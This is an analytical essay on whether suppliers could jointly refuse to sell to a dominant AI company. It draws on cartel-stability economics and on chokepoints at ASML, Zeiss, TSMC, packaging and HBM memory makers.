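Interchangeable suppliers could try to form something like a cartel, a group of firms that agree to stop competing. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, set out the standard condition for a price-fixing cartel to survive. Suppose n identical firms share a cartel profit of Π in each period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole of Π once, after which competition eliminates everyone's profit. If a unit of profit one period from now is worth δ today (the discount factor), the firm stays loyal when:

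Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ Π

The series adds up to 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A cartel of two firms needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, one of three needs 0.67, and one of a hundred needs 0.99. A period is roughly the time the other firms take to notice and respond when one breaks the agreement. If they take a month and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, the discount factor is about 0.992, which is in theory enough to sustain a cartel of up to 126 firms. So impatience does not usually prevent large cartels.

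Several suppliers may well struggle to keep refusing together when the buyer is an AI company that could soon make everything itself. The future profits from staying loyal to the group count for less because they may never arrive. The table assumes the same interest rate and a constant monthly chance that the company stops needing its suppliers.

| Expected time until the company no longer needs them | Monthly discount factor | Most suppliers that can hold together |
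|---|---|---|
| No end in sight | 0.992 | 126 |
| Two years | 0.951 | 20 |
| Six months | 0.827 | 5 |
| Two months | 0.496 | None |

One very large order also makes a cartel harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can take many months' profit at once. If the order is worth twelve months of the whole cartel's profit, three firms need a monthly discount factor of 0.97 rather than 0.67. Even two firms couldn't sustain their agreement if they expected the company to need them for only six more months. American electrical manufacturers had a similar problem in the 1950s. They shared out small, frequent orders for switchgear with a formula that chose a new winner every two weeks. But a single order for a turbine generator could equal a year's sales, which no formula could handle, so the firms had to keep talking to each other.

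Refusing one buyer is simpler than fixing prices in some respects, because the suppliers do not have to agree on prices or quotas and can keep selling to everyone else. But a price cartel brings its members money every month, whereas a supplier that refuses the AI company gives up money now to avoid a loss later. Cheating is also harder to punish. Members of a price cartel can start a price war against a cheat, but once the AI company has bought what it needs, the other suppliers may have no way to hurt the one that sold. A price cartel can also survive some cheating, whereas the refusal fails completely if three of the ten suppliers in the earlier example sell to the company.

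### What happened to real cartels

Cartels have lasted longer than many economists expected. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and about five was typical. The ten-year average came from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. Cartels were split between those that collapsed within a year and those that lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades.

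Later samples show similar results. Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) covers 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which averaged 8.1 years and 7.4 members. Their *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) identifies 524 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013. Those with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average, and the average cartel had five members. If suppliers had to hold out for only six months until a second AI company caught up, most of these cartels would have lasted long enough.

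Having more members did not make a break-up more likely among the 81 international cartels. An older American study in the 2006 review found that 64 percent of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 percent of smaller ones. These findings seem to contradict both the theory and Kokotajlo, but the samples include only cartels that formed and, in most cases, were caught. They leave out, for example, an industry with three hundred sellers that never managed to agree on anything. The large cartels in the samples nearly always had a trade association, and sometimes a government, to organise them. The studies therefore suggest that a large group can hold together once something has organised it, but they provide much less evidence about how often large groups get organised in the first place.

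Suppliers can also take years to organise. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and the cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. Suppliers facing an AI company that doubled its stock of machines every month would not have time to learn from failed attempts.

In 19 industries that historians and economists had examined closely, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, and secret cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In broader samples, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 percent of collapses. The vitamin B6 cartel collapsed because Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. An AI company with plenty of money and engineers could deliberately create new competition by financing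 a factory, so suppliers that refused together might fail even if all of them kept to their agreement.

In the international sample, a cartel was more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. General interest rates had no such effect there, but in the later American sample, cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the idea that impatient firms make poor partners, and a supplier close to bankruptcy would be an obvious first target for the AI company. Cartels were also less likely to collapse if they agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share, and more likely to collapse if they had to punish cheats.

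Almost 80 percent of the international cartels ended when antitrust authorities took action. They might otherwise have lasted longer, although some members reported a cartel only after it had stopped being profitable. Havell found in a thesis that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave, and that cartels with more of this turnover were less likely to break down. A price cartel can often survive the loss of a few small members, but a joint refusal to sell fails if those members make enough to meet the buyer's needs.

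Large customers have a mixed record against cartels. One study of American export cartels found that those selling to larger buyers broke up sooner. But Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble did little to stop the citric acid cartel they bought from, and Kellogg did little to stop the vitamin cartel. Some large buyers had negotiated better prices than their smaller competitors and were content to leave the cartel alone. Others fought back. Buyers of bromine and potash tried to produce their own, and buyers of rayon spread rumours that cartel members were cheating, hoping this would lead them to cheat. A dominant AI company could use all of these tactics faster than those buyers did.

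Cartels have occasionally refused a particular buyer. In 1992, members of a European cartel in electrical carbon products stopped supplying graphite to an East German competitor and offered all its customers lower prices. But that competitor was a small newcomer, and a dominant AI company could pay several times the usual price.

### When many suppliers might manage it

A group of suppliers probably has its best chance of refusing together during a shortage, when order books are full. If the company needs everything that ten suppliers can make, it can't do without any of them, and they have as much bargaining power as ten sole suppliers. A supplier with no spare capacity also has less to gain by cheating. If a member of a price cartel can increase its output by only 20 percent, and cheating would cost it all its future profit, a discount factor as low as 0.17 is enough to keep it loyal, however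 many other members there are. Assuming it would lose all its future profit is optimistic, though, because firms without spare capacity can't easily flood the market to punish a cheat.

Some suppliers might refuse for reasons other than profit. Fear is not enough by itself, because it raises L, and L makes little difference when Δp is close to zero. A supplier whose refusal lowers the chance of dominance by a tenth of a percentage point would have to fear a loss a thousand times larger than the profit it gives up. What would help is a reward for refusing that does not depend on the outcome. If s is the value the supplier places on having refused, whether from conviction or from the approval of its staff, customers or government, the condition becomes:

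Δp × L + s > π

Here s can be large for every member of a large group. The company can counter this by threatening that, once it has won, it will treat those who refused worse than those who didn't, which effectively makes s negative. This threat may be the stronger force if the company looks likely to win.

Rivals have sometimes cooperated out of fear. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* gives the alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany as its best example. But each country was large enough to affect the outcome of the war, so the alliance looks more like an agreement among three memory manufacturers than one among hundreds of mining companies.

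AI agents might make large groups easier to organise. About 80 percent of the international cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices to check on one another, and some paid a Zurich company called Fides to collect members' reports and send back the totals. Software agents could do this work continuously, negotiate with hundreds of firms at once and write contracts that took effect only when enough others had signed. That would save much of the time it took the Swedish brewers. However, the AI company would have better agents and could use them to find the supplier most in need of money and make it a private offer before the others finished negotiating. If the suppliers used the dominant company's own models to organise the refusal, they might also reveal to that company which of them was most likely to give in.

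## Lithography machines and the single firm that makes them

A chip starts as a blank disc of silicon, and a lithography machine prints the circuit on it with light. The finest detail that a machine can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the optics. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, gives the usual formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

Smallest feature = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

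Here λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (roughly, how wide a cone of light the optics can gather), and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower by refining the optics and the printing process. Most layers of a chip need only older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with wavelengths of 193 nanometres and up. Chipmakers use EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the densest layers of their most advanced chips. The standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and prints features down to 13 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Those figures make k₁ about 0.32. With the same k₁, ASML's newer "High NA" machines, with an NA of 0.55, should reach about 8 nanometres.

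### From tin droplet to wafer

The light comes from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 molten droplets a second, each thinner than a hair, into a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet. The second, much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects and sends into the rest of the machine.

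Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where older ones use lenses. Each mirror has dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and still loses about 30 percent of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, just under 3 percent of the light remains (0.7¹⁰), so the source has to be extremely bright.

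The light bounces off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer, while a moving stage positions the wafer to within a few nanometres. ASML's current standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. Roger Dassen, the company's chief financial officer, says that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may matter a great deal at this precision.

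### Why nobody else sells one

ASML took decades to make all this work reliably. American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s, and by ASML's account its latest light source is the product of 25 years of engineering. ASML introduced its present line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one meant for mass production in 2018. It also needed money from its customers, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company and helped pay for the research.

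Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that once led in lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. As of September 2026, they and several Chinese firms sold only DUV machines, and ASML had no commercial rival in EUV, according to KSL's *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. A Morningstar analyst dismissed as "misinformation" fears that any of them was close to catching up.

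A new entrant would face an unattractive market. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, to a few customers who had built their factories around them. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development that year, and about €23 billion since 2019, across all its products. An ordinary firm could not justify spending on that scale for a decade before its first sale. A dominant AI company might, since Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was already more than twice what ASML had spent on research and development over those seven years. ASML has no competitor today for financial reasons, but money would not be the main obstacle for the buyer in Davidson's scenario.

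### The firms behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys about 80 percent of its bill of materials from other companies. It has about 900 suppliers of parts and modules. Many parts have only one supplier, especially in EUV machines, where a second would rarely be economical.

Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is ASML's hardest supplier to replace. It is the sole supplier of ASML's mirrors and other optics, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML warns that if Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped producing for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. ASML has owned 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT's holding company since 2017. The Zeiss group owns the rest, and a foundation owns the group.

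The laser that hits the tin comes from Trumpf, another German firm, owned by the Leibinger family. ASML builds the rest of the light source itself, because in 2013 it bought Cymer, the Californian company developing it. Who owns these suppliers matters to Kokotajlo's argument because anyone can buy ASML's shares on the stock market, but a bidder for Zeiss's optics business or for Trumpf would have to persuade a foundation or a family.

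EUV lithography therefore has several chokepoints in sequence. Zeiss could stop EUV production as surely as ASML could. It is also one step further from the AI company, and stopping production would bring down its only EUV customer and leave its own EUV factories idle.

### An order book that is already full

The AI boom has made these machines scarce without anyone refusing to sell them. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 113 new lithography machines and had a net income of €5.0 billion on sales of €11.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Only 17 of those machines were EUV machines, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A standard EUV machine costs about $200 million and a High NA machine about $400 million.

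ASML (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. By July it had nearly all the EUV orders it could fill for 2027, and many for 2028.

In April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would do everything possible to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck. In October he conceded that supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that the company is considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028 and now demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Some customers want to order for 2029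 and 2030, but ASML is holding off because Dassen does not want to fill those years with orders from three customers and then have to turn away a fourth.

What limits production is less clear. ASML's annual report says Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, but Fouquet said in October that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not holding ASML back. Both statements may have been true at the time, since Zeiss has been expanding. TSMC said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to constrain its plans. But an analyst whom Lapedus quotes in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* thought TSMC might get 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027, when it wanted about 45.

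### What would happen if ASML stopped selling

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines to everyone, the existing ones would keep running, so the effect would depend on how many there are. ASML's yearly results add up to about 300 EUV machines sold from 2018 to 2025, which is consistent with the "more than 200" in Rallies' *ASML’s Installed Base Management Surges on 2025 System Upgrades and EUV Demand*. The table assumes that all 300 still work, and it leaves out machines sold before 2018 and the few High NA machines delivered after 2025.

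| Year | New EUV machines | Installed at start of year | Added by the year's deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | about 255 | 19% |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 300 | 22% |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | about 365 | 23% |
| 2028 (under study) | about 110 | about 450 | 24% |

Counting machines understates the loss, because new ones are faster. The current model prints 37 percent more wafers an hour than the one before it. If the machines in place at the start of 2027 average 170 wafers an hour (a guess) and the new ones print 220, that year's deliveries would add about 30 percent to the world's EUV capacity.

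A refusal lasting all of 2027 would therefore leave chipmakers with roughly a fifth to a quarter less capacity at the end of the year than they had planned, a serious loss for an industry that cannot meet demand. But the loss would build slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries for only six months, chipmakers would end that period with about 10 percent fewer machines than planned. Installing a new machine takes weeks or months, and a wafer can then take up to six months to become finished chips, so hardly any of the lost chips would have reached a data centre within those six months anyway.

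This weakens the argument that ASML can wait out a six-month lead. If the dominant AI company mainly wants more of today's chips, refusing to sell new machines would not slow it down until the lead was over or nearly over. The refusal would matter far more if the lead lasted two or three years, or if the company wanted ASML's knowledge to build a better machine.

### Parts, engineers and software

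ASML could put pressure on chipmakers faster by withholding service, because its machines need constant maintenance. Tin from the droplets gradually dirties the collecting mirror, parts wear out, and the settings drift. About 10,000 ASML employees look after installed machines around the clock. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales.

High NA machines depend heavily on this care. Ten were running at four customers by September 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026). UDN's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* reported that, even with ASML's engineers on hand, the machines were available only 84 percent of the time, and that ASML was aiming for 93 percent. The standard machines are more mature and are presumably available more of the time.

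Software is also part of ASML's leverage. It corrects the machine from one exposure to the next, and ASML considers it impossible to print the finest features without it. Many upgrades also consist largely of software. In an interview about its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) explained that customers want as many of these upgrades as they can get because they take little machine time and raise output at once. ASML could withhold them just as quickly. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML could also remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

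It is hard to tell from outside how fast output would fall without ASML's help. As an illustration, if 1 percent of the working machines broke down each week and nobody could repair them, 77 percent would still be running after six months. At 3 percent a week, 45 percent would be. Either loss is much larger than the 10 percent from withholding new machines for the same period. Chipmakers would try to slow the decline with their own skilled engineers, the spare parts they have, and parts stripped from a few machines.

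The owner of a working machine could also try to learn how to maintain it. ASML's experience with its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, suggests that this is possible but slow. Nearly all of them still run, but some of the electronics are obsolete and the engineers who understood them are retiring. About ten years ago, ASML began a programme to keep the machines running, for which it has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A company with very good AI would do such work faster. The work would also be easier than designing an EUV machine from nothing, because the company could copy each broken part, though the replacement might still have to come from Zeiss or Trumpf.

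### Aiming at one AI company

All of these levers act on the chipmakers that buy EUV machines (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron). Withholding service or new machines would therefore hurt all of the chipmakers' customers.

ASML could instead supply TSMC with parts and new machines only if TSMC refused the AI company's orders. ASML would then have to check that no chips reached the AI company through Nvidia or a cloud provider. TSMC could also push back. ASML's largest customer, presumably TSMC, provided 23.9 percent of its sales in 2025, and its two largest together provided 38 percent. A long dispute would seriously harm both companies.

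The shortage changes this balance, because while ASML has more orders than machines, it can turn down one chipmaker and sell the same machines to another at little or no loss. It could do this without announcing a refusal, by moving that customer back in the queue. However, this would hurt the chipmaker much more than the AI company. If ASML gave TSMC's places to Samsung, the AI company could order its chips from Samsung.

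ASML could single out an AI company much more easily if that company built its own chip factory, as Elon Musk proposes to do with TeraFab. The company would then have to join the queue for machines under its own name or that of a partner ASML would recognise. Dassen is reluctant to commit ASML's 2029 and 2030 machines in advance, which leaves room for such newcomers but also lets ASML choose among them.

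In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, for a stake of about 11 percent. Mistral is far from the frontier, so it could hardly be the runner-up Davidson had in mind. But the investment gives ASML a reason to prefer a world with several AI companies, and a source of AI that does not depend on the leading one.

### Could a rich buyer rebuild the machine in six months?

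ASML's figures give some support to Kokotajlo's idea that OpenBrain could go straight to the suppliers. If 80 percent of the bill of materials comes from outside ASML, other firms already make most of the parts. ASML's policy of "single sourcing, dual competence" presumably also means that a second firm could make some of the parts it now buys from one.

An AI company offering several times the usual salary could also assemble a good team of people from ASML, although courts might enforce the secrecy terms in their contracts. ASML warns that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and rarely found in other industries. Yet 52 percent of its staff have been there for less than five years, so newcomers evidently can learn the work from experienced colleagues. About 1,800 of its 44,000 employees, or 4 percent, leave each year. In January 2026 the company announced changes to its technology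 and IT departments that could cut a further 1,700 jobs, mostly in management.

The AI company could not buy the optics so easily. Zeiss has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, is partly owned by it, and would risk losing its most important customer by supplying a newcomer. ASML plans to build about 42 standard EUV machines in the first half of 2027, so its suppliers should be making roughly that many sets of parts. If Zeiss and every other supplier agreed to sell anyway, and the AI company bought every set and assembled them all without a mistake, it would add about 11 percent to the number of machines in the world. But ASML would then build none, so total supply would be no higher than if ASML had used the parts itself. Building more machines would require the suppliers to expand first, which has proved slow.

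ASML's own expansion is the best evidence of how fast production can grow. The company has the designs, the staff, willing suppliers and eager customers, and it still plans to grow by only about 30 percent a year. It broke ground on a new plant in Eindhoven in September 2026 and does not expect the first phase to open until 2029. It is expanding slowly partly by choice, because it fears being left with idle factories if the boom ends. An AI company without that fear could build several plants at once and accept the waste. Even so, cutting three years to six months would mean doing everything six times as fast, including pouring concrete and polishing mirrors.

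A new design takes even longer. ASML worked on High NA for almost ten years and shipped the first machine in 2023, and Intel began using it for commercial products in 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to follow in 2028 and TSMC in 2030. By September 2026 customers had exposed about 1.35 million wafers on these machines. Ten machines could do that in about seven weeks, assuming 84 percent availability and 135 wafers an hour, the rate ASML measures in acceptance tests. Most of the three years between first shipment and commercial use evidently went to other work. Engineers had to find faults, redesign parts, develop new masks and chemicals, and decide whether the machine was worth its price. Very capable AI could shorten some of that work considerably, which is the most encouraging evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but it would still need ten working machines to experiment on.

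### China's attempt and the new entrants

China has tried hardest to do without ASML. It cannot buy EUV machines because the Dutch government does not license their export there, and the state has spent years and a great deal of money trying to make its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip, and the team was struggling to match Zeiss's optics. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of September 2026, no Chinese firm was selling an EUV machine.

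A dominant AI company would have much better AI than the Chinese team, and it might be able to buy legally from Zeiss and Trumpf, whereas the Chinese team had to take parts from old ASML machines. China's schedule therefore probably overstates how long the company would need. But the Chinese team already had experienced engineers, a supportive government and parts of real machines to copy, and it still did not come close to a six-month schedule. After producing the light, it was still years from its goal.

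Western start-ups are trying other routes. Substrate, in San Francisco, raised about $100 million in 2025 to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It has shown test patterns and aims to begin production in its own factories in 2028, so it may never sell machines to others. xLight, also in California, wants to use an accelerator as a brighter source of EUV light, and in December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in it. xLight's source would feed ASML's machines, so the company would become another ASML supplier and chipmakers would still need ASML.

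If either approach works, it could remove some of today's bottlenecks, starting with the tin and the laser. An AI company could buy or copy a start-up far more easily than it could buy Zeiss. But both firms are aiming for a first result around 2028, and a light source is only part of a lithography machine. Even with a lot of help from AI, two or three years looks optimistic for a first working machine from any of these routes, and producing it in quantity would take longer. A company with a six-month lead would do better to spend its money on chips made on the machines that TSMC and the others already have.

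## Chip fabrication, packaging and memory

A foundry makes the processor for an AI accelerator about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. A customer would therefore stop receiving chips about two months after its packager refused to serve it, or about four months after its foundry did, much sooner than if ASML withheld new machines. A refusal on the first day of a 26-week lead would leave the customer without new chips for the last 18 weeks if it came from the packager, or the last 10 if it came from the foundry.

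### Who designs accelerators

Nvidia still designs more accelerators than anyone else, but cloud companies' own chips are catching up. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 15.8 million high-end accelerators in 2026, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). The firm's 2027 forecasts and growth rates imply 2026 shares of about 49 percent for Nvidia and 22 percent for Google. The same calculation with an earlier DIGITIMES forecast, in UDN's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, gives Amazon about 9 percent and Huawei about 8 percent. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share to fall to 33 percent in 2027 and Google's to rise to about 31 percent.

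These shares count chips regardless of size or price. Akimitsu's figure of 86 percent for the leading supplier presumably measures something closer to revenue. Such a measure favours Nvidia because it sells expensive chips, while Google mostly uses its own. China is also becoming a separate market. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reported that Nvidia had 34 percent of accelerator shipments there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent.

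Nvidia has a stronger hold on manufacturing capacity than on design. It reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026 (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, gives its target as 125,000. If capacity rose steadily from the first figure to the second during 2026, TSMC would package about 1.17 million wafers that year, about 70 percent of them for Nvidia. A company that Nvidia turned away could commission its own chip design, but it would still have to find a manufacturer.

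The dominant company could also buy from Google, which now supplies its TPU chips to Anthropic and Meta. A DIGITIMES analyst thinks Google has secured Taiwanese capacity more successfully than Amazon, Meta and Microsoft because it places such large orders, through the chip firms Broadcom and MediaTek. But Google also trains frontier models, so it probably has more to lose than any other seller from another company's dominance. If Nvidia and Google both refused to sell to the dominant company, it could no longer buy about 70 percent of the world's accelerators. Amazon, AMD and others would then have to decide whether to sell to it.

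Designing these chips requires specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In late May 2025 the US government ordered them to stop selling to China, but it lifted the order in early July, too soon to learn much about how Chinese designers would have coped. The vendors can let a customer's licences expire, but they cannot easily remove a copy from a computer without an internet connection. A company with very good AI could also write much of the software itself, but it would still need the foundry's detailed rules and models for each manufacturing process, which TSMC can withhold.

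### What TSMC controls

TSMC earned 75 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung earned about 6 percent and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, 5 percent. These figures include many older chips. For advanced processes, labelled 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at about 90 percent.

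TSMC's share is higher still for accelerators outside China. DIGITIMES forecasts that in 2027 TSMC's processes will account for about 86 percent of high-end accelerators and SMIC's for 14 percent, leaving practically nothing for Samsung or Intel. An AI company that cannot or will not buy Chinese chips therefore depends on TSMC, whichever designer it buys from.

TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, and Zeng gives their target capacity as 165,000 wafers a month. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). One of them is a further 3-nanometre factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan. Even TSMC, the most experienced builder in the industry, expects to take 15 to 20 months to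 get from announcing the factory in October 2026 to production in the first half of 2028.

TSMC executives said on a 2026 results call, in a transcript published by AllMind AI, that customers plan this capacity with the company well in advance. Price has little effect on who gets it. Zeng reports that TSMC raised wafer prices by somewhat more than 5 percent, during a shortage in which memory prices have more than quadrupled. A seller that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose among them, so every quarter TSMC already gives some customers less than they want. Like ASML, it could disfavour one AI company without announcing it, by giving that company a smaller allocation or a later date.

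### What a refusal would cost TSMC

TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A customer that provided 15 percent of that revenue would bring in $7.0 billion in sales and $4.7 billion in gross profit a quarter. If TSMC turned the customer away for six months and left the machines idle, it would lose at least $9.3 billion, and probably more because it would still have to pay for the factories. If it sold 90 percent of the customer's wafers to others at the same price, it would lose about $1.4 billion in sales, or about 1.5 percent of its revenue for those six months.

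TSMC has cut off a large customer before. Huawei provided about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. In May 2020 the US government barred foundries that used American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. TSMC's dollar revenue still rose in the following quarter, and by about 31 percent over the year, because other customers took the capacity. Huawei stockpiled chips between the announcement and the deadline. It did not sell a phone with a comparable Chinese-made processor until August 2023, and the process SMIC used to make it was several years behind TSMC's. In 2024 investigators found a processor made by TSMC in one of Huawei's accelerators. The processor had apparently come through another Chinese chip designer.

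A government ordered that refusal, and TSMC's management shows little desire to turn customers away on its own initiative. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that he did not want to leave "food on the table for others", according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC is even discussing whether it could use Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to run it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites people in the supply chain who thought TSMC was becoming more explicit about its bargaining power. But TSMC could also use that power to negotiate prices and terms. If a foundry openly cut off a large customer for strategic reasons, all its other customers would have a reason to develop a second source.

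### Samsung, Intel and the time it takes to move

Samsung and Intel both have the basic technology. Each brought a 2-nanometre chip to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Making large chips in quantity with few defects is harder. Counterpoint Research considers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, the key to Samsung winning more advanced orders. Halving the yield doubles the number of wafers needed for the same output. On a given process, yields are lower for accelerators than for phone chips because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect.

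On volume alone, TSMC's rivals look more useful than their market shares suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025 for their AI chips. Most advanced wafers went into phones, computers and other products. If TSMC made 90 percent of the wafers, its rivals made the other 10 percent, nearly enough for all four designers. A dominant company that took a quarter of the four designers' chips would need 3 percent of advanced wafers. Without TSMC, its buyer's index would be 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3, and about 1.7 if the other foundries' yields were half as good.

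That estimate is generous, because some of the 10 percent is Chinese and most of the rest already has customers. The company would also want more chips every year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as AI uses a larger share of them. Still, if TSMC refused to supply it, a rich buyer could probably find enough capacity at other factories, at least at 2025 volumes.

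Time is a bigger obstacle to switching foundries. Customers build each chip from their foundry's library of small circuits and follow its design rules. To move the chip to another foundry, engineers have to redo the physical layout, replace the circuits that connect it to memory and other chips, order new masks, and test the result. A new accelerator usually takes two or three years from the start of design to volume production. Moving an existing one might take a year to eighteen months, since its architecture is already settled.

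AI could greatly shorten the design work, but the wafers would still have to go through the factory. Even if the redesign took no time, a test batch followed by a production run, at 16 weeks each, would take 32 weeks. A foundry can rush a small test batch, perhaps in half the time, which would cut the total to about 24 weeks. Even then, a company that began moving to another foundry on the day TSMC refused it would receive its first chips around the end of a six-month lead.

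A company would do much better if it had prepared versions of its chip for two manufacturers in advance. In late 2021 Qualcomm began selling a phone processor made by Samsung, and less than six months later it announced a version made by TSMC. It must have started work on the second version long before it sold the first. Musk said in 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make Tesla's AI5 chip, in slightly different versions. Keeping two versions requires extra engineering, but a company with very capable AI would have plenty of engineering capacity, and the second version would protect it far better than any contract with TSMC.

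### Packaging

Most AI accelerators use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC places the processor and memory stacks next to each other on a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short connections between them, then mounts the assembly on a small circuit board called a substrate. Almost all CoWoS capacity is used for AI, whereas advanced wafers also have many other uses. The four largest American designers took nearly all CoWoS capacity in late 2024, and still took 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded it.

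TSMC increased its advanced packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. This nearly fivefold increase was far faster than ASML's planned expansion. Packaging uses much coarser patterns than chipmaking and doesn't need EUV machines. A rival with enough money could therefore probably build a replacement sooner than TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging suggests.

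The rival most worth watching is Intel, whose EMIB method connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate. TrendForce (2026) describes a reported improvement in the newest version's yield. Wei granted in October that competitors could match TSMC on cost in some cases, but he said CoWoS remained customers' first choice. He also said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he knew of nobody else who could. A company would have to change a CoWoS design to use EMIB, but that is less work than moving the processor to another foundry.

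A refusal by TSMC would be most effective if it withheld both fabrication and packaging, because a company that replaced only one would still have no accelerators. Samsung could in principle provide both, as well as the memory, so TSMC's power over a single customer depends more on Samsung's yields than on anything TSMC does.

### Three memory makers and a shortage

Each stack of HBM contains up to 16 chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three suppliers by share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix with 50 percent, Samsung with 33 percent and Micron with 18 percent. Samsung's share had more than doubled from 15 percent a year earlier, so buyers can evidently shift a good deal of their business among the three within a year.

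HBM is the largest component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the big designers' spending on AI chip components to 63 percent by the end of 2025, while packaging accounted for 15 percent and the processor itself for 13 or 14 percent. At that 63 percent share, doubling the price of memory would raise the cost of an accelerator's components by 63 percent.

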